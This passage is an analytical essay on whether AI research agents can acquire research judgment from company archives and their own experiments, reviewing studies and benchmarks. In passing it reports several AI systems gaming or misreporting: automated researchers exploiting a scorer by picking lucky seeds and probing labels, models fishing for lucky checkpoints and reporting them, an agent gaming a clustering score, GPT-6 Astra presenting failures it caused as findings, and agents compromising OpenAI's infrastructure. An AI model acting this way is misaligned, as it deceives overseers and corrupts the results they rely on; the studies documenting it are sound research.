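Anthropic used its own records to test models' judgment in the study of 129 detours mentioned earlier. The company examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher's chosen direction took the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work before that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

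Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was beating it 64% of the time. With 129 cases, chance could move either figure by eight or nine points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so these figures don't show that models choose better than researchers. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose a good next step 70% of the time, independently of each other, and a judge splits ties evenly. The second researcher would beat the first at 85% of the moments when the first had chosen badly, but at only 35% of the moments when the first had chosen well. Real researchers' mistakes are not independent, since a misleading result tends to mislead everyone, so the actual gap would be smaller. But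 even a model no better than the researchers should win more than half the time at the moments Anthropic picked.

In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of these cases. For the judge to prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions more often than not across all decisions, more than about two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be detours, which seems unlikely at a successful company. This estimate assumes that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, and that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview.

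Anthropic ran the second test to check whether the judge was biased, and the low figure shows that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude. But hindsight still makes the comparison uneven. A session shows everything that went wrong with the researcher's detour, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so its difficulties are unknown. The judge may also reward luck. If the crashes turned out to come from a corrupted data file, a suggestion to check the data would look wise even if the evidence at the time pointed to the hardware. *The Tasteful Agent* largely avoids both problems by carrying out both options, which takes far more resources than rereading old sessions.

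The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because every model was tested on the same moments and the selection could not favour the newer ones. Newer models might have become better at writing proposals that convince a Claude judge, but they probably also became better at finding the next step. The sessions tested that skill only on problems a person had already chosen.

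OpenAI also tests its models on internal records. Its safety report on GPT-5.6 describes a set of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to resolve. GPT-5.6 Sol found and fixed more of them than earlier models did, but not all of them. Answers about bugs are easier to judge than answers about detours because researchers eventually solved the bugs, so a judge has less need to guess what would have happened.

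Even so, it is hard to turn old work into a fair test. OpenAI replaced an earlier evaluation, OPQA, partly because a review showed that some of its problems could not be solved under the test conditions. Training would have the same problem. If a researcher found an answer by asking a colleague or inspecting a machine that no longer exists, a model given only the stored files may be unable to reach her answer, and training would push it to guess.

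### Looking up records or training on them

Anthropic's test could easily become a training method. A judge given the outcome of a session could supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the researchers' actual next steps would be simpler, but the model would also learn their detours. Anthropic presents the study only as a test. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training material. The private datasets might include the company's research records or consist only of data it bought.

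AI companies do let their models look up such records. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that searches the company's Slack messages, documents, code and past database queries when an employee asks a question. It adds the relevant passages to the model's input without changing the model itself. In one example, an employee asked why use of a ChatGPT feature had dropped in December. The agent replied that a logging fault had caused an undercount since 13 November. Someone with only the usage numbers might have investigated why users had lost interest.

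Searching records can already prevent some bad research decisions. Anthropic says agents with access to meeting decisions won't suggest projects the team has already set aside. An agent could also find a colleague's abandoned attempt and tell the researcher with two poor runs about it. But a search returns only a few passages, while an experienced researcher's sense of when to give up comes from hundreds of cases, most of which she could not name. A model would probably have to train on many cases to develop a similar sense.

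Meta has openly collected its employees' work to train models, though not their research decisions. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026), periodic screenshots. According to LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate dropdown menus. Meta wrote in its internal announcement that models already "excel at research and technical skills like coding", so it wanted data on more basic skills. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the data.

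### How the records could mislead

A log may show that work stopped without showing why. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and reinforcement learning fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while other models received 17.2% more. A model trained only on the run records might wrongly learn that researchers had judged dozens of experiments unpromising at once. The real reasons are recorded in other documents, but somebody would have to connect those documents to the runs.

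Xu and colleagues had to do this kind of work for ordinary company data. Their agent could read each table's column names and types, but experts had to write notes on what the tables meant and where they were unreliable. The agent learned more from the code that produced each table, which contained assumptions that the table did not. Research code might similarly show what an experiment was meant to measure, but it would rarely show that the experiment was run as a favour to another team.

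The records could also make well-funded ideas look like good ones. Suppose two methods are equally promising, and each run has a 5% chance of finding settings that work. A team that can afford 50 runs has a 92% chance of success, and a team that can afford five has a 23% chance. A model trained only on the outcomes would learn to rate the first team's taste more highly. Company logs at least include the number of runs and their cost, which papers often omit, so developers could correct for this. It would be harder to correct for managers giving more computing power to ideas they already liked, because the logs don't show how the neglected ideas would have done with 50 runs. Computing power similarly complicates OpenAI's own statistics. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the company's supply of computing power had grown too.

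Old lessons can also stop being true at larger scales, as the K2-Horizon team expected of its data mixtures. Anthropic reports that a method its agents discovered in a safety project did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. An archive full of experiments on the small models of 2023 may teach a model to reject ideas that would work now. Deleting old records would still be a mistake. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, argues that a record's value changes as questions and methods change, and cites a study in which Kozlov and colleagues searched about 22,000 old chemical measurements for reactions nobody had noticed. Old records are safest to learn from when they include each experiment's conditions, so that a model can learn that a method failed at a certain scale, not that it fails in general.

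### Privacy and secrecy

Meta's programme ran into trouble within months. Business Standard reports that employees at first could not opt out, and that more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. They feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. The company let people pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that staff across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta paused the programme in June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*) and said that participation would be optional if it returned.

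Internal research records would include frank remarks about colleagues' ideas, which are among the most useful things in them. Researchers who know that a model will learn from their messages may stop writing such remarks down. Those who expect the model to take over their work have even less reason to explain themselves fully.

Training a model on internal records also makes it harder to control which employees can learn what is in them. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that lets employees query only the tables they already have permission to see. A model trained on a restricted document cannot reliably apply such a rule, because what it learned remains part of the model whoever is using it. Anthropic simplifies access by setting a few broad security boundaries and sharing most things within each. A company could train a separate model on the records inside each boundary, but each model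 would learn from fewer records. The company might also have to leave out its most sensitive projects, which are probably where its best researchers made their hardest choices.

### Who would benefit

The chemists at Haverford made their database public. Raber's *Haverford College Researchers Mine Failed Experiments to Predict New Synthetic Materials Reactions* reports that they hoped other laboratories would add their own failures. AI companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish their research records. If training on these records improves a model's judgment, a company with a large archive could build a better research agent, use it to run more experiments, and add those to the archive. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, so its records are growing much faster than its staff. But a growing share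 of those records describes decisions that agents made.

The advantage would probably be largest for expensive experiments. A university group can run thousands of small training runs and record every one, and the Haverford study suggests that a few thousand records can be enough for a narrow task. But the group cannot recreate the records of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Published logbooks help a little. Researchers who change employers take some know-how with them but cannot legally take the archive.

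Rivals might also extract some of this knowledge by asking the finished model for advice. A company could prevent this by keeping its best research model to itself or restricting how customers use it. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic already tries to stop competitors from using Claude Fable 5 for machine-learning work that could plausibly help train frontier models.

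Nobody outside these companies can tell how large the advantage is. A company could measure it by training two copies of a model, only one of them on its archive, and having both choose between possible experiments. It would then run all of those experiments to see which copy chose better. A company that found a large benefit would have good reason not to publish the result.

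## Can AI research agents learn judgment from their own experiments?

An agent that can run experiments could learn how often new methods recover after two poor runs, without relying on a company's archive or any other written record. It could keep testing a thousand new methods after two poor runs each and count how many recovered. The researcher in the earlier example needed ten years to develop a rough sense of that rate.

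In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue for AI systems that learn from the results of their own actions. They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but probably not better than people, and that useful human data is running out. A system that learns from its own results keeps producing new data, which improves as the system does, and it can discover that experts are wrong. If experts score an agent's proposed experiments before anyone runs them, the agent cannot learn to prefer a good experiment that the experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would reward it for measured results instead. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

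### From games to research

Their best precedent comes from games. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and it found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. In mathematics, AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems did not advance from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems. They expect newer agents to do so, because these can act in the real world and collect many kinds of measurement. But research is much harder to learn from than a board game.

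One obstacle is that experiments are slow. In Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, testing one idea for training a small language model took 25 minutes on eight chips. A hundred million such tests would take about 4,750 years on the same chips.

An experiment's score also measures only part of what the researcher wants. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that sorted books into groups and scored itself on how similar the books in each group were. It raised the score by making more and smaller groups, until many held a single book and were useless to customers.

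The rules of Go define what counts as winning, whereas researchers have to choose their own goals. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on how a team built a language model with help from AI agents, found that the agents proposed 55.4% of the methods and settings but only 16.9% of the goals. People made the final choice of goal 93.4% of the time.

An agent can retain what it learns in two ways. It can write lessons down as notes and read the relevant ones before its next project, which leaves the model unchanged. Or developers can train the model on the results, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A note can record a lesson after a single experiment, people can check it, and another model can use it. But, like a textbook, it holds only what its writer can put into words. Training takes many more examples but, as with a company's records, it might teach a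 model what nobody could write down.

### Lessons kept as notes

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns by keeping notes. Given a research goal, one agent looks up the two most similar entries in a memory of research directions, drafts and revises up to 21 ideas, and ranks them by pairwise comparison. A second agent takes the winning idea, looks up the most similar entry in a memory of experimental techniques, and writes and runs the code. It gets up to 20 attempts at a first version, 12 at tuning the settings, 12 at the new method and 18 at ablations. A third agent then updates both memories. It summarises the three top-ranked ideas as promising directions, records whether the chosen idea failed, and describes how the best code prepared its data and trained its model.

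With the memory of techniques, the share of code that ran successfully rose from 34.39% to 44.56%, averaged over the four stages. At the stage where the agent implements the new method, it rose only from 20.33% to 21.57%. This may be because the notes mostly taught routine skills that every project needs, such as loading data, while each new method brings its own problems.

The memory of directions is closer to research taste, but the evidence for it is weaker. Lyu and colleagues generated ideas for 30 research questions with and without this memory, and a Gemini model compared the results. The model rated the ideas produced without the memory as less feasible in 83% of cases and less novel in 80%. Nobody ran experiments on both sets of ideas to see which worked better.

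The system calls a direction promising if it did well in the ranking, before any experiment, so that part of its memory doesn't come from experience. Only the records of failure depend on results. When Lyu and colleagues removed just the failure records, the ideas became less feasible in 63% of comparisons and more feasible in 10%, so these records seem to help. But some may be wrong, because if the second agent never gets its code to run, the third records the idea as a failure, although the fault may lie in the code. In Lee's terms, the system treats a Type C failure, which nobody can interpret, as evidence against the idea.

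### When the agent ignores its notes

Chandran and colleagues studied how agents used notes over a longer period, running them for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. They followed AutoResearch, a scheme by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a language model edits a training program, runs it, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. In the system that grouped books, where a run took between 6 and 52 minutes, a human researcher kept a file of findings for the agent. The researcher noted there that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, caused overfitting, and told the agent not to test it again. The agent tested it at least six times. In the other system, where a run took 9 to 19 hours, about five runs tested settings already recorded as failures.

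The agent justified such repeats by reasoning that "this time the context is different". This is plausible, because lessons can stop being true when the data or the scale changes, and good researchers sometimes retry a failed idea for that reason. But judgment includes knowing which changes matter, and an agent can't learn that from a note that only says what not to do. If the note had also recorded the amount of data and the model that had overfitted, the agent could at least have compared the two situations.

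The agents also kept refining an approach after it had stopped improving results. In the more expensive system, Chandran and colleagues added another model that read the history whenever progress stalled and suggested a new direction. It once wrote that the problem was how the data represented the books, not the model being trained. Over the next three runs, the share of cases in which the top six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. The history apparently contained enough for a model to recognise that an approach had stopped working, but the agent doing the work had not done so. However, there was no control group, so more runs alone might have produced the same gain.

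One remedy is to turn lessons into procedures that the agent cannot overlook. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own search program between rounds of experiments. For instance, if it has spent most of its attempts on variations of one solution, it can change the rule for choosing which solutions to develop, and undo the change if it doesn't help. The agent beat the competing search systems on all ten algorithm-design problems. But it makes these revisions within one task, with a fixed scoring method and a fixed number of attempts, so the results do not show that it would start the next task with better judgment.

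*Atria Dawn* describes the same gap in ordinary work. When a run failed, the agent kept the lesson only for that session or in written notes, while the researcher remembered it in later work. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Agents got past 23.0% of these difficulties alone, and people helped with 76.0%. In 34.7% of the tasks, a person diagnosed the problem or changed the method, and later tasks needed similar diagnoses. The report concludes that systems must absorb experience and not just look it up.

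That conclusion is based on the team's impressions, since the report gives no count of how often an agent failed to reuse a lesson. The 76.0% figure also overstates how much judgment the agents lacked. In 35.2% of the tasks, people helped by adding context or clarifying what they wanted, and an agent could not have learned most of that from its own experiments.

### Training on outcomes

Si and colleagues tried both approaches on the same two problems. One was to shorten the training of a 124-million-parameter language model, and the other was to improve a reinforcement learning method that teaches mathematics to a somewhat larger model. They built a system that takes an idea in plain words, has a language model write the code changes, runs the experiment and returns a score.

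In the first approach, the model's weights stayed fixed. Over ten rounds, the model read the results of earlier ideas and proposed variations on the successful ones, along with entirely new ideas.

| | Accuracy in mathematics | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best method the models found | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best method people found | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

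The best human result in mathematics came from a student in a Stanford course, and the best training time from a public competition. On the training-time problem, GPT-5 found better methods when it saw earlier results than when it generated the same number of ideas without them. However, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon levelled off.

In the second approach, Si and colleagues used the scores as rewards to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. At each step, the model proposed 128 or 256 ideas, the system ran them all, and training adjusted the model's weights to favour ideas that scored well. Ideas whose code failed scored zero. On the mathematics problem, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 after 40 rounds of training, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend.

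The model had learned to favour safe, simple ideas. On the training-time problem, 51 of its first 128 ideas either swapped one normalisation step for another or averaged saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 of 128 did one or the other. Its written reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning were more complicated and crashed more often. Some of the rise in the average may therefore have come from more ideas running, rather than from better ideas.

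This kind of training raises the expected score of a single idea, E[r]. A researcher who can try n ideas cares more about the best score among them, E[max(r₁, …, rₙ)], and the two objectives can favour different ideas. Suppose a safe idea always scores 50, while a bold one scores 70 a fifth of the time and otherwise crashes and scores zero. Bold ideas average 14, so training will eliminate them. Yet someone who tries 20 different bold ideas has about a 99% chance of scoring 70 at least once.

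Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas for being similar, but dropped this when they saw no clear early gain. A better coding agent might help more, since the code for bold ideas would crash less often. Si and colleagues also did not test whether training had made the model better at any other problem.

### Nine copies of Claude

Anthropic's automated researchers did not change their weights either, but they shared what they learned. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered,

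PGR = (S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak model, and C is its accuracy after training on correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked a combined 800 hours, posted findings to a shared forum and could invent new methods, so they had far more time and freedom than the two people. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest, and some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company disqualified the cheating it detected.

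The agents developed their methods on a dataset of chat responses. When Wen and colleagues applied the best method to other tasks, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems gave an improvement of half a point, which could be chance. The announcement describes the method used in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78%. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the large model's own judgments too crudely, though they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

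Anthropic got much better transfer in a later study, so poor transfer is evidently not a general rule. Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

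But both studies showed that a method transferred, not that the agent's judgment improved. An agent can find a method that works everywhere by trying hundreds of them, without getting better at choosing which to try next time. In the later study, 98% of Claude's proposals against sycophancy used the same published technique, which it refined by repeated testing. The 28 human researchers in the comparison could not test and revise their proposals, so their lower scores reflect the lack of feedback more than any difference in taste.

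Anthropic suggests that this may not matter, because a large volume of cheap experiments could make up for a lack of taste. That depends on how much each experiment costs. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. At $44 a test, roughly the cost of two hours of an agent's time in the first study, an agent with no taste can expect to spend $4,400 to find a good idea. If each test is a training run costing a million dollars, it can expect to spend $100 million. Wen and colleagues also gave the agents some help with where to look, by assigning each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap.

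### A corpus that keeps the failures

Wen and colleagues point out that agents' logs record every dead end by default and could serve as training data for later agents. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, released such a corpus, Scientist World. They selected 1,000 of 124,816 recent AI papers that were good and took few resources to reproduce. For each paper, AI agents reproduced the main result, often at a smaller scale, and wrote a task that defines what counts as an improvement. Other agents then tried to beat the paper's method, with half of the evaluation hidden from them.

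The corpus contains about 6,400 hours of these attempts. The average attempt lasted 5.4 hours and included 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. The corpus includes logs and scores for both failures and successes, which the code histories in ResearchTrails mostly lack. But as in ResearchTrails, every project comes from a successful paper, so an agent can abandon an idea but has no reason to abandon the problem.

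Lu and colleagues used the corpus to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose ideas. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of other models' reasoning and final ideas, then used reinforcement learning on 1,500 ideas that already had scores, so this second stage needed no new experiments. They tested the model on ten papers it had not trained on, both before training and after each stage. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out all the ideas, so only the ideas differed. On their scale, 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is the average size of the scores in a reference group of frontier models. The median score was 41 before training, 84 after fine-tuning and 106 after reinforcement learning.

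This is the best evidence so far that training on recorded experiments can improve a model's ideas for new problems. However, about two-thirds of the gain came from fine-tuning the small model to imitate more capable ones, which may have learned what makes a good idea from human text. Only the rise from 84 to 106 came from rewarding measured outcomes, and with ten papers it could be partly luck. The problems in those ten papers were new but of a familiar type, since the whole collection is AI papers that propose a method and measure it.

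Scientist World also offers some evidence on whether running more experiments can replace taste. Computing time and the number of steps an agent took explained at most 2% of the variation in scores, which suggests that using more of either did not help much. But all the agents had the same computing budget, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a hundred times as many experiments.

### Would the lessons carry over?

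A decisive test would have to measure what a model learned from outcomes separately from what it learned by reading about research. Developers could train one copy of a model on a corpus such as Scientist World, and a second copy on the same attempts with the scores shuffled among the ideas for each problem. Both copies would read the same ideas and reasoning, but only the first could learn which ideas had worked. A third copy, with its weights unchanged, would receive the real results as notes.

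All three copies would then choose between two directions in projects from a field the corpus does not cover, and the developers would carry out both, as in *The Tasteful Agent*. If the first copy chose better than the second, it would have learned something general from experience. Comparing it with the third would show whether that knowledge had to be in the weights or could have gone into notes.

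Such a test is feasible for small projects. The developers would need about 350 forks to reliably detect an improvement from 60% to 70% correct choices. Running both directions at each fork, at 5.4 hours per attempt, would take about 3,800 hours, which is less than Scientist World already contains.

They should also test decisions to stop. When a model recommends giving up, they should continue some of those projects anyway to see whether the projects recover. Otherwise, the mistakes of a model that always gave up early would never be detected. A few of the projects should last months, because an agent that has learned when to drop a five-hour project may have learned very little about when to drop one that has already taken half a year.

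## How good is the research judgment of current models?

Several groups tested the research judgment of AI models in the second half of 2026. None varied the models' training data, so the scores cannot directly show whether missing knowledge limits the models' judgment. The models' mistakes are more informative, because some involve knowledge that is clearly in print.

*The Tasteful Agent* tests whether models can pick the better of two research directions, judged by their outcomes. A model gets credit only if it picks the better direction regardless of which is listed first. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. A model that picked a direction at random and kept it when the order was swapped would score 50%.

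### With a score to improve

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design experiments for a problem already chosen. They wrote eight new tasks based on AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model, and kept them secret. The tested model describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result, so the tested model's own coding ability matters little. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing. They also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding agent, and they measured models against the best expert attempt at each task.

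They measured taste as efficiency:

multiplier = (hours the expert needed to reach score s) / (hours the model needed to reach score s),

where s is the lower of their two final scores, and whoever finished lower counts as having needed all 40 hours. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours therefore has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed so much between tasks. The standard was demanding in one respect, since the model's average attempt had to compete with the best human one.

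Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the tasks measure skill at optimising a score and leave out the choice of problem. Every task comes with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate, which researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the scoring method had not been hidden from the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the literature. But the experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks apparently did not require one.

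The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This is a weakness in judgment. The researcher with two poor runs would first consider whether random variation explained them. But papers and textbooks have recommended such checks for decades, so a lack of written advice is unlikely to be the cause.

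Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also gave models a score to improve, but compared their results with those of SDPO, a published method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both reran nearly identical experiments and reported the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which suggests it recognized that results vary by chance.

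These results conflict less with TasteVal's than they seem to. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 hours of computing as the models, whereas SDPO is one of the ideas that worked well enough to be published, out of all those that researchers tried. Nobody knows how often a capable researcher with 3,000 hours of computing would find an idea as good as SDPO.

Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably read about SDPO in training. Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding SDPO, but neither model matched the paper's result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. It was in much the same position as the researcher with two poor runs, except that it had good reason to think the method worked. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. These models had both the idea and the evidence for it, though the paper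 may have left out settings they needed.

### With researchers as the standard

Most research choices can't be scored within hours, so other tests measure whether models make the same choices as researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 135 proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, strongly confident after the discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, and the other leading models did about as well as guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate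 that other researchers would agree with the original researcher 77% of the time.

To get labels that reliable, they had to discard most of the judgments they had collected. They checked how often researchers agreed about two proposals written for the same question:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
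| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement among the researchers. They clearly agreed only in the judgments they still felt strongly about afterwards, which were fewer than a fifth of the total.

Suppose the researchers share a standard, and each applies it correctly with probability a, independently of the others. Two of them will then agree with probability

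a² + (1 − a)².

If the researchers share a standard, agreement of 68% implies that each applies it correctly 80% of the time. Agreement of 53% implies only 62%, which is little better than chance. But each researcher may instead have her own standard. Recordings of the discussions suggest that both noise and real differences played a part. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they made different predictions that an experiment could test, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which no experiment would resolve.

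For most of these proposals, the researchers' scores showed little sign of a common standard that a model could have failed to learn. This is some evidence against the idea that a research community has such a standard and that newcomers absorb it by taking part. However, the group was small and fairly junior, and some members judged topics outside their own area.

Some of Fable 5's errors have a simpler explanation. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, models tended to prefer the one that answered it better, even though they were instructed not to focus on that. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

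In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged agents' research proposals against what a whole field later chose to work on. They gave agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with papers published between January and August 2026. For citations, they measured how much the reference lists of proposals and papers overlapped. For ideas, they used a language model to check whether any proposal shared a paper's problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Because researchers seldom duplicate one another's work, they also scored the 2026 papers against each other in the same way to get a human baseline. The agents reached 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. Their proposals matched the papers' problems much more often than the papers' approaches.

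To test whether the proposals that matched no paper were good ideas the field had overlooked, eleven reviewers rated a sample of proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They put the expected success of the papers at 71 out of 100 and of the proposals at 50. Proposals with no matching paper averaged 47, so they do not seem to be overlooked good ideas. But matching is a poor measure of quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas and received the lowest ratings.

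The human level is also hard to reach for reasons unrelated to taste. A group that published in August 2026 could build on work from that spring, which the agents' literature did not include. The group also knew how its experiments had turned out. None of the six models was a leading one such as Opus 5.5.

Extra public text did not help the agents much. Four of the six models may have read some of the 2026 papers in training, yet they matched fewer ideas than the two trained before 2026. Giving agents an overview of the area's most common tasks and methods also made little difference. This could be because researchers choose their approaches using unpublished knowledge, such as early results and colleagues' advice, or because models make poor use of what they have read.

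### With an open question

The two rejected papers mentioned earlier come from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the research questions from two strong but unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked the original researchers to grade the result as conference reviewers.

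The original researchers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents failed at testing and developing those hypotheses. They tried their most ambitious ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, dropped them when the results were poor, and never really returned to them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

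Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all of this, because the agents received good criticism while they worked. A reviewing tool read each draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but it had no good papers to judge, and Kirgis and colleagues note that it might reject everything. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way on one of the questions. Neither paper was close to acceptance, though two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach.

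Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78, so it was roughly as efficient as the best experts when it had a set problem and a quick score. The same model did badly when it had to decide what evidence would answer a question.

Epoch AI found a similar difference when it gave models tasks from its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment, and met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the standard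 for employees.

### Missing knowledge or poor feedback?

Models therefore tend to do well when they can quickly find out whether an experiment worked, and badly when the answer takes months or experts disagree about it. The SDPO study is a partial exception, because models did badly even though they had a score to work with.

Like AI's successes in mathematics, this pattern doesn't show whether written knowledge or quick checking matters more, because the decisions that papers describe least, such as which problem to choose and when to abandon it, are largely the ones that take longest to check. Even the success of small models trained on journal placements fits both explanations, since each label provided information about editors' standards and also corrected the model's guess.

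A high score does not show that public text is enough to teach research taste, because most developers do not disclose their training data in detail. Opus 5.5 may have learned to design experiments from papers, from explanations that experts were paid to write, from Anthropic's own records, or from reinforcement learning on thousands of small experiments. The same uncertainty applies to the newer Claude models' better suggestions in Anthropic's replayed sessions. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case any improvement would be a by-product of general progress, but outsiders cannot check this. K2 Horizon, one of the models in IdeaTaste, is an exception because its training data is public. Researchers could search that data for the knowledge a test requires, but the model scored low, so there is little success to explain.

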